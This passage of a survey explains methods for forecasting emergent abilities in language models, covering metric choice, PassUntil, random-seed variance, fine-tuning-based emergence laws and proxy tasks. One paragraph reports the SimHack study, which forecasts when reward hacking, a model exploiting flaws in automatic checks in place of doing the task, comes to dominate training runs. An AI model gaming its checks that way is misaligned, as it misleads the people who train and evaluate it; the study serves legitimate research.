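Comparing two scores on the same task avoids that problem. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. On a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 as models grow, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, while the Brier score goes from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24.

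Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities. One family of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly.

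Chance may explain some of the published cases as well. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, and anyone searching all the combinations for sharp rises will probably find a few by luck. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is nearer 90,000.)

These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce jumps like the published ones, and that it did so in several prominent cases. The paper says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

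### Measuring very rare successes

If small models rarely succeed, a forecaster can try to measure how often they do and extrapolate from that, without changing what counts as a success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method they call PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in each attempt, and a program checks each answer until r have passed, where r is 1 or 2. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimate is 0.05%. To limit computation, they stopped trying a question after about 100,000 attempts.

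They expected the success rate to follow

success rate ≈ exp(−c · p^(−a))

which has the same form as the formula for accuracy above, with the length of the answer absorbed into c. It also resembles the formula OpenAI used for HumanEval. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line, which is easy to extend:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − a · log p

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest. In their first method, they fitted one curve to the average over the whole test. In their second, they fitted a curve to each question, because a small model may already have mastered the easy questions while its success rate on the hard ones is still close to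 zero. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, they estimated its success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

| Test and training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
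| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The forecasts that used a separate curve for each question had relative errors of 0.05%, 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. Only the first appears in the paper's abstract, and it is so much smaller than the others that luck probably contributed. Still, Emoji Movie, a task that asks which film a row of emojis represents, was a standard example of an emergent ability. Even a forecast with a 19% error is informative when an ordinary test would have recorded the success rate as zero.

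The forecasts extended only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, and that model's success rate was still below 10% on every test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same line continues to a success rate of 50% or 80%. PassUntil also requires answers that can be checked automatically, and it does not work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

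Even a very low success rate can matter. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who can check answers automatically and try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a dangerous ability, a score of zero on a 100-question test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Faster growth than the formula allows

Hu, Liu and colleagues also found abilities that the formula does not fit. They tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, such as an odd way of writing dates. On five tasks, the success rate increasingly outpaced the straight line, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so parts of the curves were missing.

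Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step of a task follows their formula with its own values of c and a, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the straight line, so having many steps does not cause this acceleration. Progress on the easy steps drives the early gains, and the slowest-improving step eventually holds the whole task back. An all-or-nothing score multiplies the probabilities of success on each step, which made the ten-token example so steep. It can thus make an ability look abrupt on an ordinary graph without explaining why growth speeds up once the forecaster has allowed for the scoring.

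They suggest instead that a network contains several circuits, groups of connected parts that can each solve the task. Suppose one circuit starts out better but improves slowly with scale, while another starts out worse and improves quickly. If the network's success follows whichever is better, it grows faster once the second circuit overtakes the first. A curve with two circuits fitted the data better than the original formula, but it has more adjustable numbers, which would help it fit whether or not the circuits exist. Hu, Liu and colleagues call their test superficial. They only fitted the curves and did not use them to predict a larger model's score.

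If the explanation is right, even precise measurements of small models can mislead forecasters, because the circuit that will matter in the large model contributes almost nothing to the small models' successes. In the first section's notation, that circuit's strength is part of u.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Koyejo and other colleagues traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts from the loss on the correct option, which converts directly into the probability of that option among everything the model could have written. The next step divides this probability by the total probability of the listed options. The last step takes the most probable option as the model's answer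 and marks it right or wrong.

The second step takes the wrong options into account. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

A larger model can even give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still answer incorrectly. In a made-up example, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 among all possible continuations and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model, which has learned what answers to such questions look like, gives the correct option 0.05 but one tempting wrong option 0.08. It answers incorrectly, although its loss on the correct option is 3.0, compared with 3.9 for the small model.

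Schaeffer et al. (2024) measured how strongly each question's score correlated with compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for the loss on the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect. When probability moves between wrong options, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the correct option, so the changes do not balance out as random errors would.

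The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but a smooth score can still be hard to predict. Here the Brier score was much less closely related to compute than the loss on the correct option was, because it also depends on the wrong options.

One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be feasible, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together in these models. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The 2024 paper measures correlations across models whose scores were already known. It does not test the remedy by forecasting the scores of new models.

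### When only a complete answer will do

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under another score but argues that emergence still matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei also rejects the complaint that jumps come from plotting scale on a logarithmic axis. Developers increase scale by multiples, as Google did with PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the jump in arithmetic is still visible on a linear axis.

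Wei is right that exact match is the score that matters for a sum, but another score could still be better to extrapolate from. He grants this, and says that a smooth score would be very valuable if it predicted the abrupt one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. In the 2022 paper, he and his coauthors found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their accuracy stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise.

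A smooth score does not determine the all-or-nothing score. Suppose a model averages one wrong token per ten-token answer. If the errors are independent, 35% of its answers are fully correct. If every answer contains exactly one error, none are fully correct. If all the errors fall in one answer out of every ten, 90% are fully correct. A family of models could therefore go from 0% to 90% on exact match while its average number of wrong tokens stayed the same, and a forecaster watching only that average would miss the jump. PassUntil avoids this problem by measuring complete successes directly, so the forecasts of Hu, Liu and colleagues are closer to what Wei wanted, though only over a small range of model sizes.

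Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, takes a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches one metre. The abruptness comes from the measure, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say, but many real tasks resemble the hurdle. A long chain of reasoning, for example, succeeds only if every step works, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

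A forecaster who knew the steps in a task could measure progress on each. Barak objects that we often do not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it. An unsolved research problem has no obvious parts to score, unlike a sum, which can be scored digit by digit. He concludes that even if we can forecast a model's loss precisely, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

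The 2023 rescoring by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is weak as a forecasting method because they chose token edit distance for tasks on which they already knew that accuracy jumped. Some transformation will always straighten a rising curve once the whole curve is known. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 2024) that the 2023 paper does not explain which scores will rise abruptly, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. A real test of the method would fix the smooth score and the rule for converting it into exact successes before anyone had seen the larger model's results. Even then, the method would not cover every case, since some jumps also appear under smooth scores, as Wei and Du and colleagues report.

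All these methods also need a test to score, so none of them helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning in the months before researchers discovered it.

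## Why identical training recipes can give different abilities

Two training runs with the same architecture, text, compute and hyperparameters can still produce models with different abilities if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, chiefly the initial parameter values and the order of the training text. Developers usually train one model at each size, so in most capability forecasts the seed is part of u, the omitted variables.

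Pretraining loss hardly depends on the random seed, though scores on particular tasks can vary much more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the losses of five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The spread was nearly as large when only the initial parameters or only the order of the text varied.

A forecaster can train many models of one size with different seeds and measure how widely their scores vary. Adding the seed to the input variables would not solve the problem, because the same seed gives a small network and a larger one initial parameters that have no meaningful relation.

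### Hundreds of copies of the same small model

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add or to count, using 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out every number from the first to the second. Training problems were up to length 35 for addition and 30 for counting, and the test problems were length 40 and 60, so a model could pass only by applying the procedure to longer problems than any it had trained on.

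At many sizes, the addition models fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. The graph of score against size therefore depended on the random seed. On the counting task, with the same data and hyperparameters, seed 93 produced the most abrupt jump of all 250 seeds and seed 205 the steadiest rise. A jump appears when the run at one size falls in the low-scoring cluster and the run at the next size falls in the high-scoring one.

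As the models grew, the most common result on the addition task stayed low and then rose sharply at a certain width (the number of attention heads per layer, which move information between tokens) or depth (the number of layers). The mean over all 200 seeds rose much more evenly, as did the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% and the average score of those runs.

The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Similarly, one-layer networks of every width failed on counting sequences longer than those they had trained on, although they were nearly perfect at the training lengths. So a real threshold exists, but at a smaller size than the one where most runs succeed. Someone who trains one model per size will probably overestimate it.

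These scores required exact answers, which can create artificial jumps. The researchers therefore rescored the addition models using loss. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged these values over all answers, and still found two clusters. They used the highest loss because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. The clusters might be less distinct under an ordinary average loss.

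### A worked example

Suppose a failed run scores 5% on a test and a successful run scores 90%. If w is the share of runs that succeed, the mean score is 90w + 5(1 − w). The table shows four model sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score | Chance that five runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 90% | 1% |
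| 0.8 | 73% | 90% | 0.03% |

The mean score rises by 17 points at each step, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. No run scores 39% or 56%, the means at those two sizes, so the mean poorly describes the model a developer will get.

Now suppose that a laboratory trains one model at each size. There is a 23% chance that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. The threshold has a 15% chance of appearing one size lower and a 15% chance of appearing one size higher. In 39% of cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, and the laboratory may conclude that scale made the model worse.

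Repeating the training a few times helps only a little. At the second size, two in five models can do the task, so five runs will all fail about 8% of the time. A laboratory that sees five failures may wrongly conclude that models of that size cannot do the task.

### Forecasting the chance of success and the score given success

Zhao, Qin and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should predict two quantities separately, the probability that a run succeeds and the score it gets if it does. In general,

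mean score at scale x = w(x) · S(x) + (1 − w(x)) · F(x)

where S is the average score of successful runs and F that of failed ones. The forecaster estimates w and S at several small sizes, extends each curve to the planned size, and reports the result as a distribution, such as "a 60% chance of about 90%, and otherwise about 5%".

In the example, a laboratory that trained 200 models at each of the two smallest sizes would see about 40 successes and then about 80, a clear sign that the ability was emerging. A laboratory that trained one model at each size would see two failures 48% of the time and would have nothing to extrapolate. The method is expensive because precise estimates need many runs. If the true share is 0.4, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs and about 22 with five. The method also gives no warning below the minimum capacity, where w is zero regardless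 of the number of seeds.

The share of runs that succeed and the average score of successful runs do not always move together. On the counting task, widening a four-layer network first lowered the mean accuracy across all runs and then raised it. Among runs with an accuracy above 50%, the mean rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a fall in the share of successes. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), an early workshop version of the work, reported that depth affects the chance of success and width affects the score of successful runs. The counting results show that width can also affect the chance of success.

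*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why this chance would rise gradually with size, based on a simpler problem. A few of many switches control a light bulb, and flipping any one of those few always turns the bulb on or off. A network has to learn from examples which switches matter. The researchers trained two-layer networks 50 times for each combination of width and number of examples, and found that extra width could make up for a smaller training set. In their account, some neurons happen to start with connections that let them learn the right switches from less data, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron.

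If each neuron independently had one chance in a thousand of starting out this way, the probability that a network with r neurons contained at least one such neuron would be 1 − 0.999^r. That is 10% for 100 neurons, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. This illustrative calculation shows how the probability of having a skill can rise smoothly with network size even when each network either has the skill or lacks it.

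In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast a distribution of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model in post-training earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check instead of doing the task. They wanted to know at which training step at least half of a model's attempts would be hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe reached that point at different steps, so they built a simulator that generates many possible runs.

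They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight untried recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the median step were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%, because five runs are a small sample. The simulator relies on reference runs on the same training problems, in which the model has already exploited the flaws in question, so it can forecast when a known behaviour will take over but not which new one will appear.

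### Two clusters in a pretrained language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly available model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds for each mixture.

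With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. With 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times as large, consistently reached that level with 10% and split into clusters only at lower shares.

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores 0% is not giving valid answers. The low cluster consists of models that had not relearned the multiple-choice format, and the high cluster includes some that knew the format and little else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that chance affects whether a model learns how to answer than that it affects how much the model knows. This distinction matters less for forecasting MMLU scores, because earlier work had attributed the jump in those scores to learning the format.

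The clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, clusters appeared among the weak models in the loss but not in accuracy. The ordinary training losses of the same 80 models, however, formed one smooth hump. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same text have the same task scores at a given loss. Given these results, that may be true only on average near a threshold.

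A third experiment tested English grammar. English speakers turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question by moving the main verb's "can" to the front, even though "can't" comes first in the sentence. The researchers trained small transformers on examples that fitted both a rule of moving the main verb's auxiliary and a rule of moving the first auxiliary, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. They again used 80 seeds per setting.

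Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule. The larger models therefore differed more from one another than the smaller ones did. Mean accuracy can also rise abruptly. As the researchers increased the share of other training sentences that favour the correct rule, it jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share reached 10%.

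### Whether seeds matter for the largest models

The 80 Qwen models all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in its last layers. Eighty models pretrained from scratch could differ more from one another, because the whole network would start from different values, or less, because pretraining uses far more text.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest public set of fresh runs, 50 in total, with ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had loss spikes during training. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions. On two science tests, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so two models with the same total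 score can get different questions right.

Individual skills in these same models depended more visibly on luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. With only ten runs per size, the true failure rate at either size could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The successful runs acquired the skill at widely different points in training, when particular attention patterns formed. A benchmark that averages over many such skills can look stable even if each skill depends partly on luck.

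Results are mixed on how much the random seed affects the abilities of models with more than a billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with three different seeds averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable. Fixing the order of the training text did not remove the differences.

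In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike across seeds, while the smallest models' did not. Predictions of rare words, however, were less alike at the end of training than at the start. The largest models they tested had 410 million parameters, so extending the trend to models a thousand times as large is speculative.

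Developers do the largest training runs only once. Even much smaller experiments often use a single seed because repeats are expensive. *SPICE* (2026) gives this reason for its own pretraining runs, which include models with 134 million parameters. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs only one run, the variation in a benchmark score between the last few checkpoints. Across 20 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. This measure is a useful estimate of ordinary noise, but if the one run succeeded, its checkpoints would not reveal other seeds' failures, even if half of those seeds would have failed.

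In most of the experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, most runs succeeded once the models were large enough. This suggests that seeds matter little for abilities that a model is easily large enough to learn. But forecasters are mainly interested in tasks that the next model may be only just large enough to learn, and researchers have hardly tested how seeds affect those tasks at large scale. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.12 points on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. On MMLU, the models were still at chance when training stopped after 210 billion tokens. The researchers also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion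 tokens. Nobody knows whether it would have jumped at the same point with a different seed.

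## Predicting a task's take-off from fine-tuned models and easier questions

In the hard version of the forecasting problem, every available model scores at chance, as the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues do on MMLU, and the forecaster has to say whether the next one will too. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this emergence prediction in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Take-off is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance. If every model so far scores near 25% on a four-option test, take-off could come at the next model size, at a hundred times the compute, or never.

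Berti and colleagues describe a study of BIG-Bench by Ye and others, which found emergent tasks harder to predict than other tasks but not entirely unpredictable. However, *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) points out that such studies usually fit their curves to data that include models past the threshold. PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, so on those tests a forecaster who has only models below the threshold needs another measurement of them, one that already changes with scale.

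### Fine-tuning weak models on the task

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it moves take-off towards weaker models. On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few worked examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves take-off further in the same direction.

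To turn this into a forecast, they take six to nine checkpoints of one small model and fine-tune each on random subsets of the task's training examples, from the full set down to a small fraction of it. For each amount of data, they plot the score against the pretraining loss L and describe it as a flat stretch followed by a straight rise:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before take-off, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, through what they call the emergence law:

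E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

They fit A, B, k, α and C together, giving more weight to the smallest subsets because these are closest to no fine-tuning. Then they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, which is five for MMLU. The result is the loss at which a prompted model should take off.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that k is 0.05, α is 1, C is 1.75 and the best available model has a loss of 2.0. With natural logarithms, E is 2.15 for 3,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.04 for 300. The best model's loss is below both values, so its fine-tuned scores are above chance. For five examples E is 1.83, so the prompted model should stay at chance until developers reduce the loss to 1.83. The loss formula gives the size or compute this would take. Unlike Du and colleagues, the forecaster gets an estimate of the threshold before any model has crossed it.

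Nobody knows why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that is already there, and Snell and colleagues cannot say which. Changing the weights seems to be necessary. Even a very restricted weight update moved the take-off on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did, but learning an optimised prompt without changing the weights hardly moved it. Without an explanation, forecasters have only an empirical fit to rely on when they extend the emergence law from a few hundred examples down to about five.

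### How well the emergence law predicted take-off

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted it to checkpoints of the smallest model, which never clearly took off, and used the two larger models to find where take-off happened. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

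| Benchmark | Predicted loss at take-off | Actual loss | 90% interval | Largest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the actual loss, the criterion for success. That margin can span a fairly large difference in compute. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, a loss difference of 0.1 separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one, which took 2.6 times as much compute. The intervals were too narrow, since the actual loss lay outside them on MMLU and CoLA. On CoLA, take-off came in a weaker model than predicted, which is the worse mistake for anyone who needs time to prepare safeguards.

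To measure how far ahead of take-off their method worked, they removed the latest checkpoints from the fit, one after another, until the forecast failed. On MMLU, the forecast still worked using only models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, while the first model past take-off was trained with almost 5 × 10²² FLOPs.

Failed forecasts were often far off. On MMLU, removing two checkpoints raised the error from 0.041 to 0.076, and removing a third raised it to 0.664. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint raised it from 0.003 to 0.985. The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Snell and colleagues normally drew two random subsets of each size. Using only the first subset of each size gave an error of 1.557 on CommonsenseQA, and using only the second gave 0.035. An error of 1 or more would put the predicted loss either well above that of models already known to be at chance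 or far below that of any model in the study. A forecaster would probably notice this, but would then have no forecast.

They also repeated the whole procedure on a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mixture of text. They measured the loss of both series on C4 and correctly predicted that the second would take off on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The predicted losses were 2.31 for the second series and 2.25 for the first, and the true values were 2.32 and 2.23. So the method can work when the training text changes, provided that the forecaster has small models trained on the new text.

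Their most ambitious forecast concerns APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solve 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solves 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predict take-off at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if the training text stays the same. Another way of estimating the uncertainty widens the range to 225–830 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test the forecast.

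### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can stay flat while its parts change. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Four models of increasing size answer 30%, 45%, 35% and 60% of the easy questions correctly, and 20%, 5%, 15% and 40% of the hard ones. Their overall scores are 25%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A forecaster who sees only the overall scores will not expect the fourth model's improvement.

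Wu and Lo found something like this when they tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tests of emergent abilities, including MMLU, an arithmetic test and a set of questions in Persian. They scored each answer as −(1 − q)², where q is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the listed options, so scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (perfect). They sorted the questions by difficulty, using the average score of the models below take-off. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again and kept rising. The overall score began to climb at around the same level of compute as this second rise.

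Two MMLU questions show the pattern in three Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters. One question asks which of four foods comes from cacao seeds, and the models gave "chocolate" a probability of 37%, 71% and 32%. The other asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, and the models gave the correct option, "None of these", a probability of 11%, 2% and 18%.

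Wu and Lo tentatively suggest that on hard questions the models first learn a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 29% to an option that would be right if the word "doesn't" were missing and 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, their explanation, also tentative, is double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

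Some of the gap between the groups is built in, because the same small models are used both to sort the questions and to plot the curves. If those models were only guessing, the questions they happened to get right would count as easy. But guesses unrelated to size would produce two flat lines at different heights, not curves. Wu and Lo also applied the procedure to three tests on which performance improves steadily with scale, including HellaSwag, and found no opposing trends. The choice of score does matter. When they used the raw probability of the correct option, without dividing by the total, the declines disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian tests.

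Their forecasting procedure, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below take-off. It has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty.
2. Fit one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the scores on the easy group (degree 5) and another to the scores on the hard group (degree 2).
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the small models.

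On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, which an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also did fairly well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted too large a rise and the S-shaped curve predicted none. Wu and Lo show these comparisons in graphs and do not report numerical errors.

Wu and Lo had an easier task than a real forecaster would. They located each take-off by eye on the complete curve, at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU, and fitted their polynomials to all the models below it. A real forecaster would not know where that point was, and might have no models close to it. Most of the forecasts kept their shape when Wu and Lo discarded the models nearest to take-off, but one for MMLU failed when they lowered the cutoff by a factor of only 1.6. Higher-degree polynomials also forecast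 poorly for both groups. If the scores on hard questions have fallen and begun to level off, a parabola fitted to them has to turn upwards eventually, whether or not the models' scores do.

The method is so far limited to multiple-choice tests. Wu and Lo tried to extend it to unscrambling words, where only an exact answer counts. They found a graded score that separated easy from hard words, but it was too loosely related to exact-answer accuracy for them to convert a forecast of the score into a forecast of accuracy.

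### Forecasting one ability from others

A small model that cannot do the task in question can usually do some other tasks, and its scores on these may be informative. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, used such proxy tasks to forecast tool use, the ability to call outside programs, as measured by a benchmark called T-Eval. They started from 42 ordinary benchmarks and gave each a relevance score, the correlation across existing models between results on that benchmark and results on T-Eval. They also gave each a robustness score:

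robustness = variance between models trained on different texts / variance between models trained with different seeds

Scores on a benchmark with a high ratio depend more on differences in training than on luck. The forecast is a weighted average of a model's early scores on the selected benchmarks, with more weight on the relevant and robust ones.

A later version, *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, calculates the variance ratio from five small models in the numerator and three in the denominator. Variances from so few models are very imprecise. Even if text and luck had equal effects, the ratio could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 39 (the 95% range for normally distributed scores).

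Zhang and colleagues report that their weighted average ranks models by eventual tool use more accurately than early loss does. A developer can use this ranking to choose between training recipes, but not to predict when tool use will appear. Calculating the relevance scores also requires some models that can already use tools. The method therefore suits a developer whose own models lack an ability that other models have, but it cannot forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

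*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a weak model predicts each next token in a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. For example, it records whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. The measurement needs no correct answers from the weak model, which may be able to predict the tokens in a solution even when it cannot solve the problem itself.

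Patel and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the benchmarks, and on ARC-Easy its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss. All these results come from a single training run. For hard reasoning tests, they extrapolated the measure but did not forecast accuracy, so they did not test whether it can predict when a model will begin to solve such problems.

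### What a forecaster must already have

All of these methods require a specific task with known answers, so they cannot forecast abilities that have no test. The emergence law also requires training examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured the results on a separate validation set. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a laboratory would have to collect examples of it and deliberately train models to do it. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

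The later model must also resemble the earlier ones. The models in the emergence-law experiments differed mainly in size and amount of training text, and Snell and colleagues do not know whether the law would hold for a very different architecture or for a model trained to imitate another model. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the data, architecture and hyperparameters stay fixed between the early checkpoint and the end of training. Wu and Lo are less strict, since their 56 models came from many developers. But compute is their only input variable, so u contains everything else that differs between the models.

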